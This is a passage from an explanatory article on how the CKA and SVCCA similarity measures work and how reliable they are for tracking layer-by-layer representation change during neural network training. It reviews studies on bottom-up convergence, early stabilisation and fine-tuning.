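# How reliable are CKA and SVCCA for measuring how neural network representations change during training?

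## What do CKA and SVCCA compute?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compare the internal representations of neural networks. Each takes two tables of numbers, recorded from two networks or from one network at two points in training, and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced the older method at Google Brain and used it to study how networks learn. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA as a better tool in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Statisticians had known its linear form since 1976 as the RV coefficient. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes CKA as "a standard tool" for studying how training changes language models.

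Much of what researchers believe about the order in which layers learn comes from these two scores. In this literature, "early" can mean near the input ("early layers") or near the start of a training run ("early in training"). Researchers use the scores to find out whether layers near the input also settle early in training.

### From a network to a table

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers made of neurons. Each neuron uses adjustable weights to combine the outputs of the layer below into one number, its activation. Training changes the weights in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one of those steps, so that anyone can later run the partly trained network. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters with 154 checkpoints each: one at the start, one after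 every 1,000 steps, and ten extra ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Later series of checkpoints are also public. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for instance, uses 37 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B, one per 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000.

To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same inputs through both and records one layer's activations in each. For each checkpoint, $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons give an $n \times p$ activation matrix, where each row holds the layer's response to one input and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a layer's representation as this matrix, so the representation depends on the chosen inputs.

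Rows represent different things in different studies. In a language model, a row is often a token (a word or a piece of one), though some researchers average over a whole text. Convolutional image networks apply the same neurons to each patch of an image. When Raghu and colleagues compared a convolutional layer with itself at another point in training, they gave every patch position its own row.

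Both methods start by centring the data, subtracting each neuron's mean from its column so that only differences between inputs remain. A neuron that outputs 7 for every input becomes a column of zeros. A neuron's variance is the average square of its centred values. Variance can also be measured along a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and each later component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

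The obvious way to compare two tables would be column by column. Across separately trained networks this fails, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the short argument. Let neuron $j$ have incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, a constant $b_j$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}_j$. For an input $\mathbf{x}$ the layer then passes on

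$$\sum_j \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{x} + b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Shuffling the neurons only reorders the terms of a sum. The weights now sit in different places, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out, but the network computes the same function. Two networks with different random starting weights therefore have no reason to give neuron 12 the same job.

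One could try to undo the shuffle by pairing each neuron of one network with a partner in another. *Convergent Learning* (2015) looked for such pairs, and also for matches between groups of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tried pairing neurons across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. It correlated every neuron with every neuron of the other copies over 100 million tokens, then repeated the search in a randomly rotated version of the other layer as a baseline. Correlations exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model, and for about 4% in the small one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on small models at three checkpoints and found that the share rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. The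 0.5 cutoff is a convention, and lowering it to 0.4 roughly doubles the share, but most neurons still lack a partner.

Neurons keep their numbering across checkpoints of a single run, so neuron 12 is the same unit at step 1,000 and at step 100,000. CKA and SVCCA ignore this correspondence because their designers wanted scores that also work between networks.

### SVCCA, step by step

Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the space its neurons span, without giving any single neuron special status. They had some evidence that this is the right unit of analysis. When they projected a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier onto 25 directions chosen using SVCCA, accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. They needed far more than 25 neurons to match that accuracy when they kept individual neurons instead.

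Call the two centred activation matrices $X$ and $Y$. The procedure begins with a singular value decomposition of each, which factors the table into three parts:

$$X = U_X \Sigma_X V_X^\top.$$

Each column of $V_X$ is a principal component, a weighted combination of neurons. The $i$-th column of $U_X$, written $\mathbf{u}_X^i$, contains each input's position along the $i$-th component, with the whole column rescaled to length 1. $\Sigma_X$ contains the singular values, one per component. The square of the $i$-th singular value, written $\lambda_X^i$, is proportional to the variance along the $i$-th component. The same goes for $Y$.

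SVCCA then keeps only as many of the largest components as it needs to account for 99% of the variance, and discards the rest as noise. Raghu and colleagues give two versions of this rule. Their main text uses variance, which is the sum of the squared singular values, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values themselves. The appendix version never keeps fewer components and can keep many more, so two people who both report "SVCCA at 99%" may have used different rules.

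They justify dropping low-variance directions with a thought experiment. Suppose layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C each have 200, including exactly the 50 in A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful to the network in C. Canonical correlation analysis alone finds 50 perfect matches and nothing else whether A is compared with B or C, although A summarizes B well and C poorly. Dropping low-variance directions first distinguishes the two cases, provided B's noise has low variance.

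What survives, $X'$ and $Y'$, goes into canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936. CCA finds a direction in each table such that the inputs' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible. Then it finds the next best pair, subject to being uncorrelated with the pairs before it, and continues until the smaller table runs out of directions. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

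$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{w}_i,\,\mathbf{v}_i}\ \operatorname{corr}(X'\mathbf{w}_i,\ Y'\mathbf{v}_i),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the weights that mix the columns of each table. The SVCCA score is the plain average,

$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i,$$

with $m$ the number of directions left in the smaller table.

A plain average gives a direction that barely passed the truncation threshold the same weight as the largest one in the layer. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, followed networks through training and found that many of the correlations with the final state kept changing long after performance had levelled off. They interpreted those directions as noise that lowers the average. They proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces the average with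 $\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $\sum_j |\langle \mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{x}_j\rangle|$, where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction as a pattern over the inputs and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the column of neuron $j$, so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the original activations. The weights come from only one of the two tables, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the result.

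### Linear CKA

CKA compares how the two layers arrange the inputs relative to one another, without matching neurons or directions between the layers. For each layer, it takes the dot product between the rows of every pair of inputs, which is large when the layer responds to both inputs strongly and in the same way. These dot products form the $n \times n$ Gram matrix, $XX^\top$ for one layer and $YY^\top$ for the other. Both matrices have one row and one column per input, so their size does not depend on how many neurons either layer has.

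The score is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices when one reads each as a long list of numbers. That cosine also has a form that avoids building them:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $Y^\top X$ contains the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, so the numerator is their total squared overlap. Dividing by each layer's overlap with itself makes the score 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as measuring the angle between these matrices. Other versions replace the dot product with a nonlinear similarity function, or kernel, but Kornblith and colleagues saw little difference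 in most of their experiments and made the linear version their default. There is also a debiased version because the standard estimate tends to be too high on small samples, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

On the face of it, averaging correlations between directions and taking a cosine between Gram matrices have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues showed that they are close relatives by rewriting both in terms of principal components. Write $o_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_X^i, \mathbf{u}_Y^j\rangle^2$ for the squared overlap between component $i$ of $X$ and component $j$ of $Y$. For CCA they used the average of the squared correlations, which they call $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$. The two scores are then

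$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1}{c_X\,c_Y}\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}\,\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j$$

Here $p_1$ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The constants $c_X = \sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}$ and $c_Y$, defined the same way for $Y$, only keep the score between 0 and 1. The overlap $o_{ij}$ is 1 if the inputs vary along component $i$ of $X$ in the same pattern as along component $j$ of $Y$, and 0 if the two patterns are uncorrelated. CCA adds up these overlaps without weighting them, while CKA multiplies each one by the two components' eigenvalues $\lambda$, which measure how much variance each component carries.

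The directions with the most variance dominate CKA, while CCA weights all directions equally. CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so a pair with nine times the variance on both sides gets 81 times the weight. SVCCA is a crude compromise that gives equal weight to directions above its variance cutoff and none to the rest. Kornblith and colleagues favor CKA's weighting because, they argue, networks trained from different seeds tend to agree in their large components, and distances between examples depend mostly on those components. How few directions determine a CKA score in practice depends on how unequal the layer's variances are.

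### Changes that leave a score alone

Every similarity score is designed to be unaffected by some differences between representations. Rotating the activation space preserves all distances and angles between inputs and doesn't change the linear CKA or SVCCA score. The same is true of reflecting the space or reordering the neurons. Multiplying a whole layer by a nonzero constant doesn't change either score, and neither does adding a constant offset, because centring removes it.

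Plain CCA goes much further and returns the same score after any invertible linear map, even one that stretches one direction a thousandfold and shrinks another. Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance because multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues answered that training is sensitive to such a map even if the finished function is not. In the linear case, gradient descent learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, so stretching and shrinking directions changes what a network learns first. They also proved that no score with this invariance can distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided both activation tables have full rank.

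SVCCA has only part of CCA's tolerance. Stretching a small direction can lift it above the 99% line and change which components survive.

| Measure | After a rotation | After uniform scaling | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | same score | same score | same score |
| SVCCA | same score | same score | same score only if the retained space stays the same |
| PWCCA | can change | same score | can change |
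| Linear CKA | same score | same score | can change |
| Procrustes distance | same distance | changes | can change |

The last row needs a definition. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference between two activation matrices after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$ of one onto the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_Q \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

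The starred norm is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, whereas the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. Large shared directions therefore count for less in this measure than in CKA. A value of zero means a perfect match. Users often rescale both tables to unit size before computing it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict a known label, such as a word's part of speech. Its accuracy shows how easily that information can be extracted from the layer. Unlike CKA and SVCCA, a probe requires labels, and it tests for one property at a time.

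### Four pictures and two neurons

A layer small enough to work out by hand shows how the scores differ. The network is given four pictures: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. At the end of training, the layer has two neurons. One separates cats from dogs with the values (3, 3, −3, −3), and the other separates indoors from outdoors with the smaller values (1, −1, 1, −1). Both sets of values already have mean zero, and their sums of squares are 36 and 4, so the animal neuron carries 90% of the variance.

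Suppose an earlier checkpoint has the same animal neuron, but its faint neuron produces (1, −1, −1, 1), a pattern with no obvious meaning. This pattern is uncorrelated with both patterns in the final checkpoint. The 99% cut keeps both components, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and SVCCA gives their mean, 0.5.

CKA compares the dot products between the activations for each pair of inputs. In the final layer, the indoor cat has activations (3, 1) and the outdoor cat has (3, −1), so their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8. The indoor cat's dot product is −8 with the indoor dog, (−3, 1), and −10 with the outdoor dog, (−3, −1). At the earlier checkpoint these last two values are swapped, and so are the outdoor cat's dot products with the two dogs. The rest of the Gram matrix, the table of all these dot products, is identical. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results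 gives 1,296, and doing the same with each matrix and itself gives 1,312. CKA is therefore 1,296 / 1,312, or 0.99.

In the reverse case, the earlier checkpoint has the right indoor–outdoor neuron, (1, −1, 1, −1), but the strong neuron produces the meaningless pattern, (3, −3, −3, 3). The canonical correlations are again 1 and 0.

| Measure | Only the strong pattern matches | Only the faint pattern matches |
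|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 2.8 | 8.5 |

All of these numbers are valid. 0.99 describes the first case fairly if the faint neuron was noise. But if the task required detecting whether the animal was indoors, half of what the layer had to learn was still missing, and 0.5 seems closer to the truth. We can't tell from the scores which of these is the case.

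The example also shows that the choice of cut can change the score a lot. If the strong neuron's values in the first case are raised from 3 to 10 at both checkpoints, it carries 400 parts in 404 of the variance, just over 99%. The cut by variance then removes the faint neuron from both tables, and SVCCA rises from 0.5 to 1. Under the formula in Raghu and colleagues' appendix, the strong neuron makes up only 20 parts in 22, so both components stay and the score is still 0.5.

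### One layer against its own final state

To study training, researchers keep the inputs and the layer fixed and vary only the checkpoint. If $X_t$ is the layer's activation matrix at step $t$ and $X_T$ is the one at the last step, they compute the score of $X_t$ against $X_T$ for every saved $t$. Raghu and colleagues did this, and also compared every layer at each step with every layer at the end, which gives a grid of scores per step. Morcos and colleagues also used the final step as the reference for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, applied SVCCA to language models, partly because it let them make comparisons across time without evaluating directly on annotated text.

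In the more recent *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used linear CKA to compare each layer during training with the same layer at the final checkpoint. They took five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and ran the last batch of training data through checkpoints at step 0, at steps 1 to 512 in doublings, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then about every 10,000 steps up to 143,000. Pythia is a transformer, the usual design for language models, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The researchers compared what each layer adds, separately for attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token by itself. CKA on the residual stream would have measured something different, because the stream also contains what earlier layers added.

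The reference can also be a model from another training stage. *PRISM* (2026) runs identical text through a base model and the versions produced from it by later training stages, averages each layer's activations over the tokens of a prompt, and computes linear CKA between stages. The scores depend on the input text. In the last layer of one 40-layer model, the CKA between the base model and the next stage was about 0.89 on Wikipedia text and about 0.63 on mathematics problems, even though the weights of both models were unchanged.

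When the final checkpoint is the reference, plotting the score against training steps gives one curve per layer. Every curve ends at exactly 1 because its last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. These plots are the basis for two claims. The first, bottom-up convergence, is that the curves for layers near the input reach their final level before those for later layers. The second, early stabilisation, is that the curves for most layers are already high after a small part of training.

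## Which findings say that early representations stay stable?

Researchers often cite bottom-up convergence and early stabilisation together, since both come from the same plots. They also tend to include two other claims. One is that an early phase of training has effects that later training doesn't remove. The other is that fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, barely changes the layers near the input. All four could be described as "early representations stay stable", but testing them requires different comparisons.

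| Claim | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Layers near the input converge first | The curves of different layers, each scored against its own final state |
| Most layers settle early in training | Each layer part-way through the run with the same layer at the end |
| An early phase leaves a lasting mark | Two finished models that had different early training |
| Fine-tuning barely changes lower layers | Each layer before and after fine-tuning |

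None of these implies any of the others. Layers could settle strictly in order from the input upwards and still need the whole run. They could also all settle at the same moment, after 5% of training. Early training can have a lasting effect even if representations never stop changing, because two runs that begin differently can both keep changing without ever becoming the same. A layer that doesn't change during fine-tuning may have been changing until the last step of the original training.

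### Layers near the input converge first

In two image classifiers, Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input came to resemble their final state sooner than most of the layers above them. One classifier was convolutional and the other was residual (with extra connections that carry activations past some of its layers). They trained both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to compare every layer at several points in training with every layer at the end. A recurrent language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, showed the same bottom-up convergence. Based on this pattern, they proposed freeze training, which stops updating the lower layers part-way through a run.

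Raghu and colleagues wrote that networks "broadly" converge from the bottom up, except for the very top layers, though their abstract leaves out both qualifications. The following year, Saphra and Lopez wrote less cautiously that "we know" lower layers converge more quickly. Raghu and colleagues published their result as colour grids and curves and set no threshold for convergence, so it shows the order in which layers settled but not how early any of them did.

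The top layers may be an exception because the final layers of a classifier have to produce the right labels, which leaves them less freedom than the middle layers. When Raghu and colleagues compared two copies of the convolutional network with different starting weights, the first and final layers were similar across the copies and the middle layers differed more. If the images constrain the first layers and the labels constrain the final ones, we would expect the middle layers to settle last, which differs slightly from layers settling in order from bottom to top.

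The grids also contain fewer independent observations than rows. Some rows belong to batch normalisation layers, which mostly rescale the output of the layer before and so nearly duplicate its row. In the residual network, skip connections make many layers resemble earlier ones, which produces stripes in the grid. A long sequence of layers converging in order is weaker evidence when several of them share most of their content.

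Saphra and Lopez found the opposite order in their own language model, where the first layer converged slightly after the second. The model was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from word to word. They trained it on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or full passes through the data. After each epoch, they ran a test corpus through the model and used SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance, to compare each layer with the same layer at the end of training.

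They suggested that the amount of data explains the difference, since their model had already seen a lot of text in its early epochs. This is plausible because their batch size and sequence length imply about 160,000 weight updates per epoch, so the layers could have settled from the bottom up before the first measurement. Two layers also allow only one comparison, and the difference between them was small. The bottom-up order clearly isn't guaranteed at the time scale on which people save checkpoints, but it would be a stretch to call this result a refutation.

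Another result from the same study fits badly with the idea that lower layers reach their final form and then stop changing. Saphra and Lopez trained separate networks to predict labels such as a word's part of speech or the topic of its article, then compared these trained networks with the language model after each epoch of its training. The language model's first recurrent layer initially became less similar to all of them. Its embedding layer, which is even closer to the input and turns each word into a list of numbers, became less similar to theirs as training went on. Saphra and Lopez interpreted this as a layer first learning simple properties useful for any language task and then replacing them with more specialised ones.

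The order seems to disappear in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a residual convolutional network (ResNet-18) for 4,000 epochs, mostly on CIFAR-10. They kept the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, small and constant, and continued training long after both networks fitted their training data perfectly. For each layer, they computed linear CKA between many pairs of epochs instead of only comparing each epoch with the final state.

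The result is one map per layer, on which a period of training with little change appears as a block of high scores. In the vision transformer, these periods began and ended at about the same epochs in encoder blocks 4 to 12. In the ResNet, the layers changed at different times.

This seems to conflict with results from the Pythia language models, which are also transformers. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that layers nearer the input converged faster at all five sizes they tested. The discrepancy may come from the data (images or text) or the training schedule (4,000 passes over a small dataset or about one and a half over a huge one). But the two groups also measured different things. Sharon and Dar took the output of each whole encoder block, which includes what earlier blocks passed along through skip connections, and they attributed the synchrony to those connections. Diehl Martinez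 and colleagues took only what each attention or MLP component adds. Layers that share most of their content will look synchronised even if their own contributions settle one after another. Nobody seems to have run both measurements on one model, which would help show whether this explains the conflict.

Sharon and Dar's ResNet also shows a more basic problem with the plots. CKA between the first layer and its random starting state stayed very high throughout training, and could come close to 1 late in the run. Kornblith and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, with a score slightly above 0.8 for the first layer of a ten-layer network. A layer like this starts training with a high score against its final state, so it will be the first to cross almost any threshold, regardless of how much it has learned by then.

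To check whether the first layer really stayed the same, Sharon and Dar trained a linear probe on it at each sampled epoch and counted how often the probes from two epochs gave the same answer across 1.25 million points in the space of possible images. These scores varied more than CKA did, and Sharon and Dar concluded that the layer's task-relevant features had changed significantly. A plot of bottom-up convergence also needs to include each layer's score at step 0. If one layer rises from 0.9 to 1 and another from 0.1 to 1, comparing when they pass 0.9 mostly measures where they started.

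### Most layers settle early in training

The main evidence for early stabilisation in language models comes from Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who compared earlier checkpoints of five Pythia models with each model's final checkpoint on one batch of text. At 20% of training, the average CKA across the layers of the largest model (2.8 billion parameters) was 0.8 for the MLP outputs and 0.7 for attention. In the two smallest models (70 million and 160 million), it was around 0.5.

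Larger models also approached their final state more smoothly. Layers near the input converged comparatively quickly in models of every size. In the larger models, more of the later layers converged soon after, while many layers of the smaller models reached their final state only towards the end of training.

In the abstract, Diehl Martinez and colleagues write that "nearly all layers in larger models stabilise early in training", within the first 20%. Elsewhere they write that the layers "resemble" their final state by then, and that wording fits the numbers better. A layer that scores 0.7 at 20% of training still has 0.3 to gain in the remaining 80%, and it's hard to call that stable without knowing what a difference of 0.3 means. Individual layers could also score well below 0.7, since the reported numbers are averages.

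Diehl Martinez and colleagues use a second definition of "early" in the same paper. To test whether convergence is associated with properties of the weights, they divided layers into those that converge early and those that don't, counting a layer as early if its CKA reached at least 0.45 by 10% of training. But the small models, the example of slow convergence, averaged about 0.5 at 20% of training. A layer could therefore pass the 0.45 test and still look much like a typical layer in a model that supposedly hadn't settled. The cutoff may be good enough as a heuristic for dividing layers into two groups, but passing it is little evidence that a layer is stable in the ordinary sense.

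Using this cutoff, Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked at effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a weight matrix substantially uses. For attention, early convergence was associated with high effective rank. The correlation between the two yes-or-no labels was 1.00 in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.73 in the largest model. The 70-million-parameter model has only six layers, so its perfect correlation is less striking than it looks. For the MLP weights, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.11 as models grew. They describe the relationship as purely correlational.

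Learning rate also complicates the comparison between sizes, because the two change together in the Pythia series. The smallest model trained with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and the largest with 0.00016, about a sixth of that. A model that takes larger steps may keep moving away from its earlier states for longer, so we can't determine from these data whether size or learning rate matters more for the speed of convergence.

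The full run is 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, so 20% of it is nearly 29,000 steps and about 60 billion tokens. That is early in this run but still a large amount of text. Any finding of early stabilisation also depends on when the researchers stopped training. If the models had trained for ten times as long, the same checkpoint would have been at 2% of the run, and its score against the new final state could well have been lower.

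One batch of text is also a narrow basis for judging stability, even with millions of tokens, because the score averages over everything in the batch. A layer could have stabilized for common words while still changing for computer code, and the average might hardly show it. Diehl Martinez and colleagues list as a limitation that the models come from one family, trained on one mostly English dataset. Other researchers have since broken the activations of the same Pythia models into individual features, which is a finer test than one score per layer.

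Whether a representation looks stable during training can depend on the measure. Saphra and Lopez also trained probes, small classifiers with one nonlinear step, to read word categories from their LSTM's layers at each epoch. The probes' accuracy stayed fairly flat over training, which on its own would suggest that the representation stabilised almost at once. But SVCCA similarity to the final state kept changing, and the model kept getting better at predicting words.

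Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. They suspected that a probe can succeed by memorising each word's most common category, which is possible with almost any representation that keeps words apart. This is a good reason to distrust flat probe curves, but it doesn't show that SVCCA tracked the right changes. The probe and SVCCA results are also consistent with a layer that had word categories available from the first epoch and then changed in ways that mattered for other things or didn't matter at all.

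They also used SVCCA to compare the model at each epoch with the final state of a second model, identical except for its random starting weights. The score rose during training but peaked near 0.64. They treated this as a practical ceiling for comparisons between models, although the maximum possible score is 1. A curve that compares a run with its own final state always ends at 1, so this ceiling doesn't apply to it.

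A plateau in a similarity plot can also concern something other than the stability of early representations. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a small vision transformer for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, and computed CKA and SVCCA on 1,000 validation images throughout training. Average CKA and SVCCA both fell quickly at first and then levelled off, although the abstract describes a progressive decline throughout training.

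Kapil and Upla compared layers within the same checkpoint, never a layer with its own later state. They found that the average difference between layers levelled off, which can look like early stabilisation. But all the layers could keep changing together without affecting that average, and Sharon and Dar report such synchronised change in a vision transformer.

### An early phase leaves a lasting mark

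Researchers look for a lasting mark of early training by training two models differently at first, then training both the same way and comparing the results. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, first trained a 14-layer language model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic derivations, where the task is to write the next step of a proof. They then discarded the parts of the model tied to a vocabulary, kept the transformer layers in between, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A baseline model started from random weights and trained only on the web text. Two more models started with other artificial data, either nested brackets or simple algorithms such as sorting.

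Cheng and colleagues computed linear CKA between each of these models and the baseline at the final checkpoint, using last-token activations from 15,000 held-out texts. The logic-trained model resembled the baseline less than the other two did, especially in layers 4 to 9. The logic phase had supplied little more than 2% of its training tokens. They show the scores as colour maps, so the gap is hard to quantify.

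The logic-trained model averaged 87.4% accuracy over 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the baseline. Their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was almost the same, at 11.07 and 11.18. The accuracy gap adds to the CKA evidence that the models differ, but neither result identifies what the middle layers kept from the logic phase.

Some of the CKA gap may be chance, because two baseline models with different random weights would also score below 1 against each other. Cheng and colleagues trained only one full run per condition, but they did train three seeds of each model for 10 billion tokens. The pattern of similarity between a model's own layers was nearly the same in every seed, with correlations above 0.99. This doesn't settle how much of the gap is chance, because layer 6 could relate to layer 7 in much the same way in each seed even if layer 6 of one seed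 were quite unlike layer 6 of another. The other two artificial starts are a better control, because those models also entered the web-text phase with different weights from the baseline and ended up closer to it.

This experiment also doesn't show that the representations stayed stable, because Cheng and colleagues compared finished models with one another and didn't compare the logic-trained model with its own state at the end of the logic phase. Its representations may have changed enormously during training on web text and still ended up different from the baseline's.

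*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* includes the comparison between seeds that is missing here. The researchers started from a French language model already trained to fill in masked words. One copy continued this task on biomedical text. Another switched to predicting the next word for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked words. On 500 held-out medical texts, the two copies differed by an average of 56.5% (1 minus CKA). The difference was already 49.7% between two copies that never switched and varied only in their random seed.

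The average effect is fairly small, and the noise is large. In the lowest 8 of the 22 layers, however, the difference was 5 to 44 times the seed noise, while in the middle and upper layers it was about equal to the noise. The difference also lasted, changing by only 0.6 percentage points over 8 billion more tokens of masked-word training. Freezing the lowest layers during the detour removed most of the improvement on medical tasks, so the change in those layers seems to affect more than the score.

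The detour began after the model had finished its original training, so it is stronger evidence that a temporary phase can have a lasting effect than that the beginning of training is special. The affected layers also differed between phases, with the effect appearing in the lowest layers here and in the middle layers after the logic phase.

The results differ again for midtraining, a phase in which developers mix specialised data into general training before fine-tuning. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained models of the Pythia design on web text for about 61,000 steps. For some models, computer code made up 20% of the data from step 6,000 onwards. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on code and used linear CKA to compare the models' states before and after fine-tuning, with programming problems and ordinary web text as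 inputs.

The final layer changed less during fine-tuning in the midtrained models than in those without midtraining, but after fine-tuning the two groups were highly similar by this measure. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that both groups reach similar representations in different ways, and that midtraining leaves less to change during fine-tuning. The pattern was weaker on web text.

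Midtraining still had an effect after fine-tuning on Python code. The 70-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.50 with midtraining and 2.66 without, and the 410-million-parameter model had 1.97 and 2.15 (lower is better). CKA scores for whole layers were apparently too coarse to show a difference that clearly affected predictions. The representations may have ended up so alike partly because fine-tuning used a high learning rate. For the smallest model, the peak rate was 0.001, more than three times the peak in the original training.

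Without using CKA, Liu and colleagues also found evidence that timing matters. When they started adding code after about 12 billion tokens, a mix with 80% code gave the best results on code. When they waited until 105 billion tokens, the 80% mix did substantially worse than a mix with 10%. They suspect that the model had become less able to adapt by then. That would make early training more influential, but it wouldn't mean that the model's early representations were final.

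### Fine-tuning barely changes the lower layers

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, mainly affects the top layers and doesn't make the model forget what it had learned about language. This study is the usual source for the claim that early representations stay stable.

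The study on the next-word detour mistakenly cites this finding as a CKA result. Merchant and colleagues used probing classifiers, representational similarity analysis and ablations, which disable parts of a model to see what changes. Representational similarity analysis, like CKA, compares how two representations arrange the same inputs relative to each other, which may explain the mistake, but it is a different score. If anything, support from three kinds of method makes the finding more convincing, but it can't count as a success for CKA.

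The original finding was also less uniform than the later summary, which describes the lower layers as remaining stable. The effect depended on the task. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about a passage, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, caused fairly shallow changes. Fine-tuning it for dependency parsing, which requires working out the grammatical links between words, reconfigured most of the model. Fine-tuning also had a weaker effect on sentences from outside the domain of the fine-tuning data, so a researcher who measured only on such sentences would see more stability than one who used the task's own text.

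The midtraining experiments fit the general pattern, since the clearest effect was in the final layer. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* shows where the pattern can fail. Continued training on medical text changed the middle and upper layers heavily, whether the model kept its original task of filling in masked words or switched to predicting the next word. The lowest eight layers changed little with the original task but a lot with next-word prediction. Lower layers can therefore look stable because the new training doesn't require them to change, and the score doesn't show whether a different task would have changed them.

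## Can a few directions or data points decide the score?

A single direction or a handful of inputs can determine almost the entire similarity score, so everything else in the layer could change without much effect on it. This matters for all four claims about early stability, because they depend on the score describing the whole layer.

### One direction out of a hundred

Suppose a layer's activations vary along 100 directions. The first has an eigenvalue (variance) of 100, and the other 99 have an eigenvalue of 1 each. Between two checkpoints, training leaves the first direction exactly as it was and replaces the other 99 with patterns unrelated to anything in the old layer. Only one pair of components still overlaps, so Kornblith and colleagues' eigenvalue formula gives

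$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 99 \times 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}099} \approx 0.99.$$

SVCCA's 99% variance cutoff keeps 99 of the 100 directions. One of them has a perfect match and the rest have none, so the SVCCA score is about 0.01. If training had instead replaced the first direction and kept the other 99, SVCCA would be about 0.99 and CKA about 0.01.

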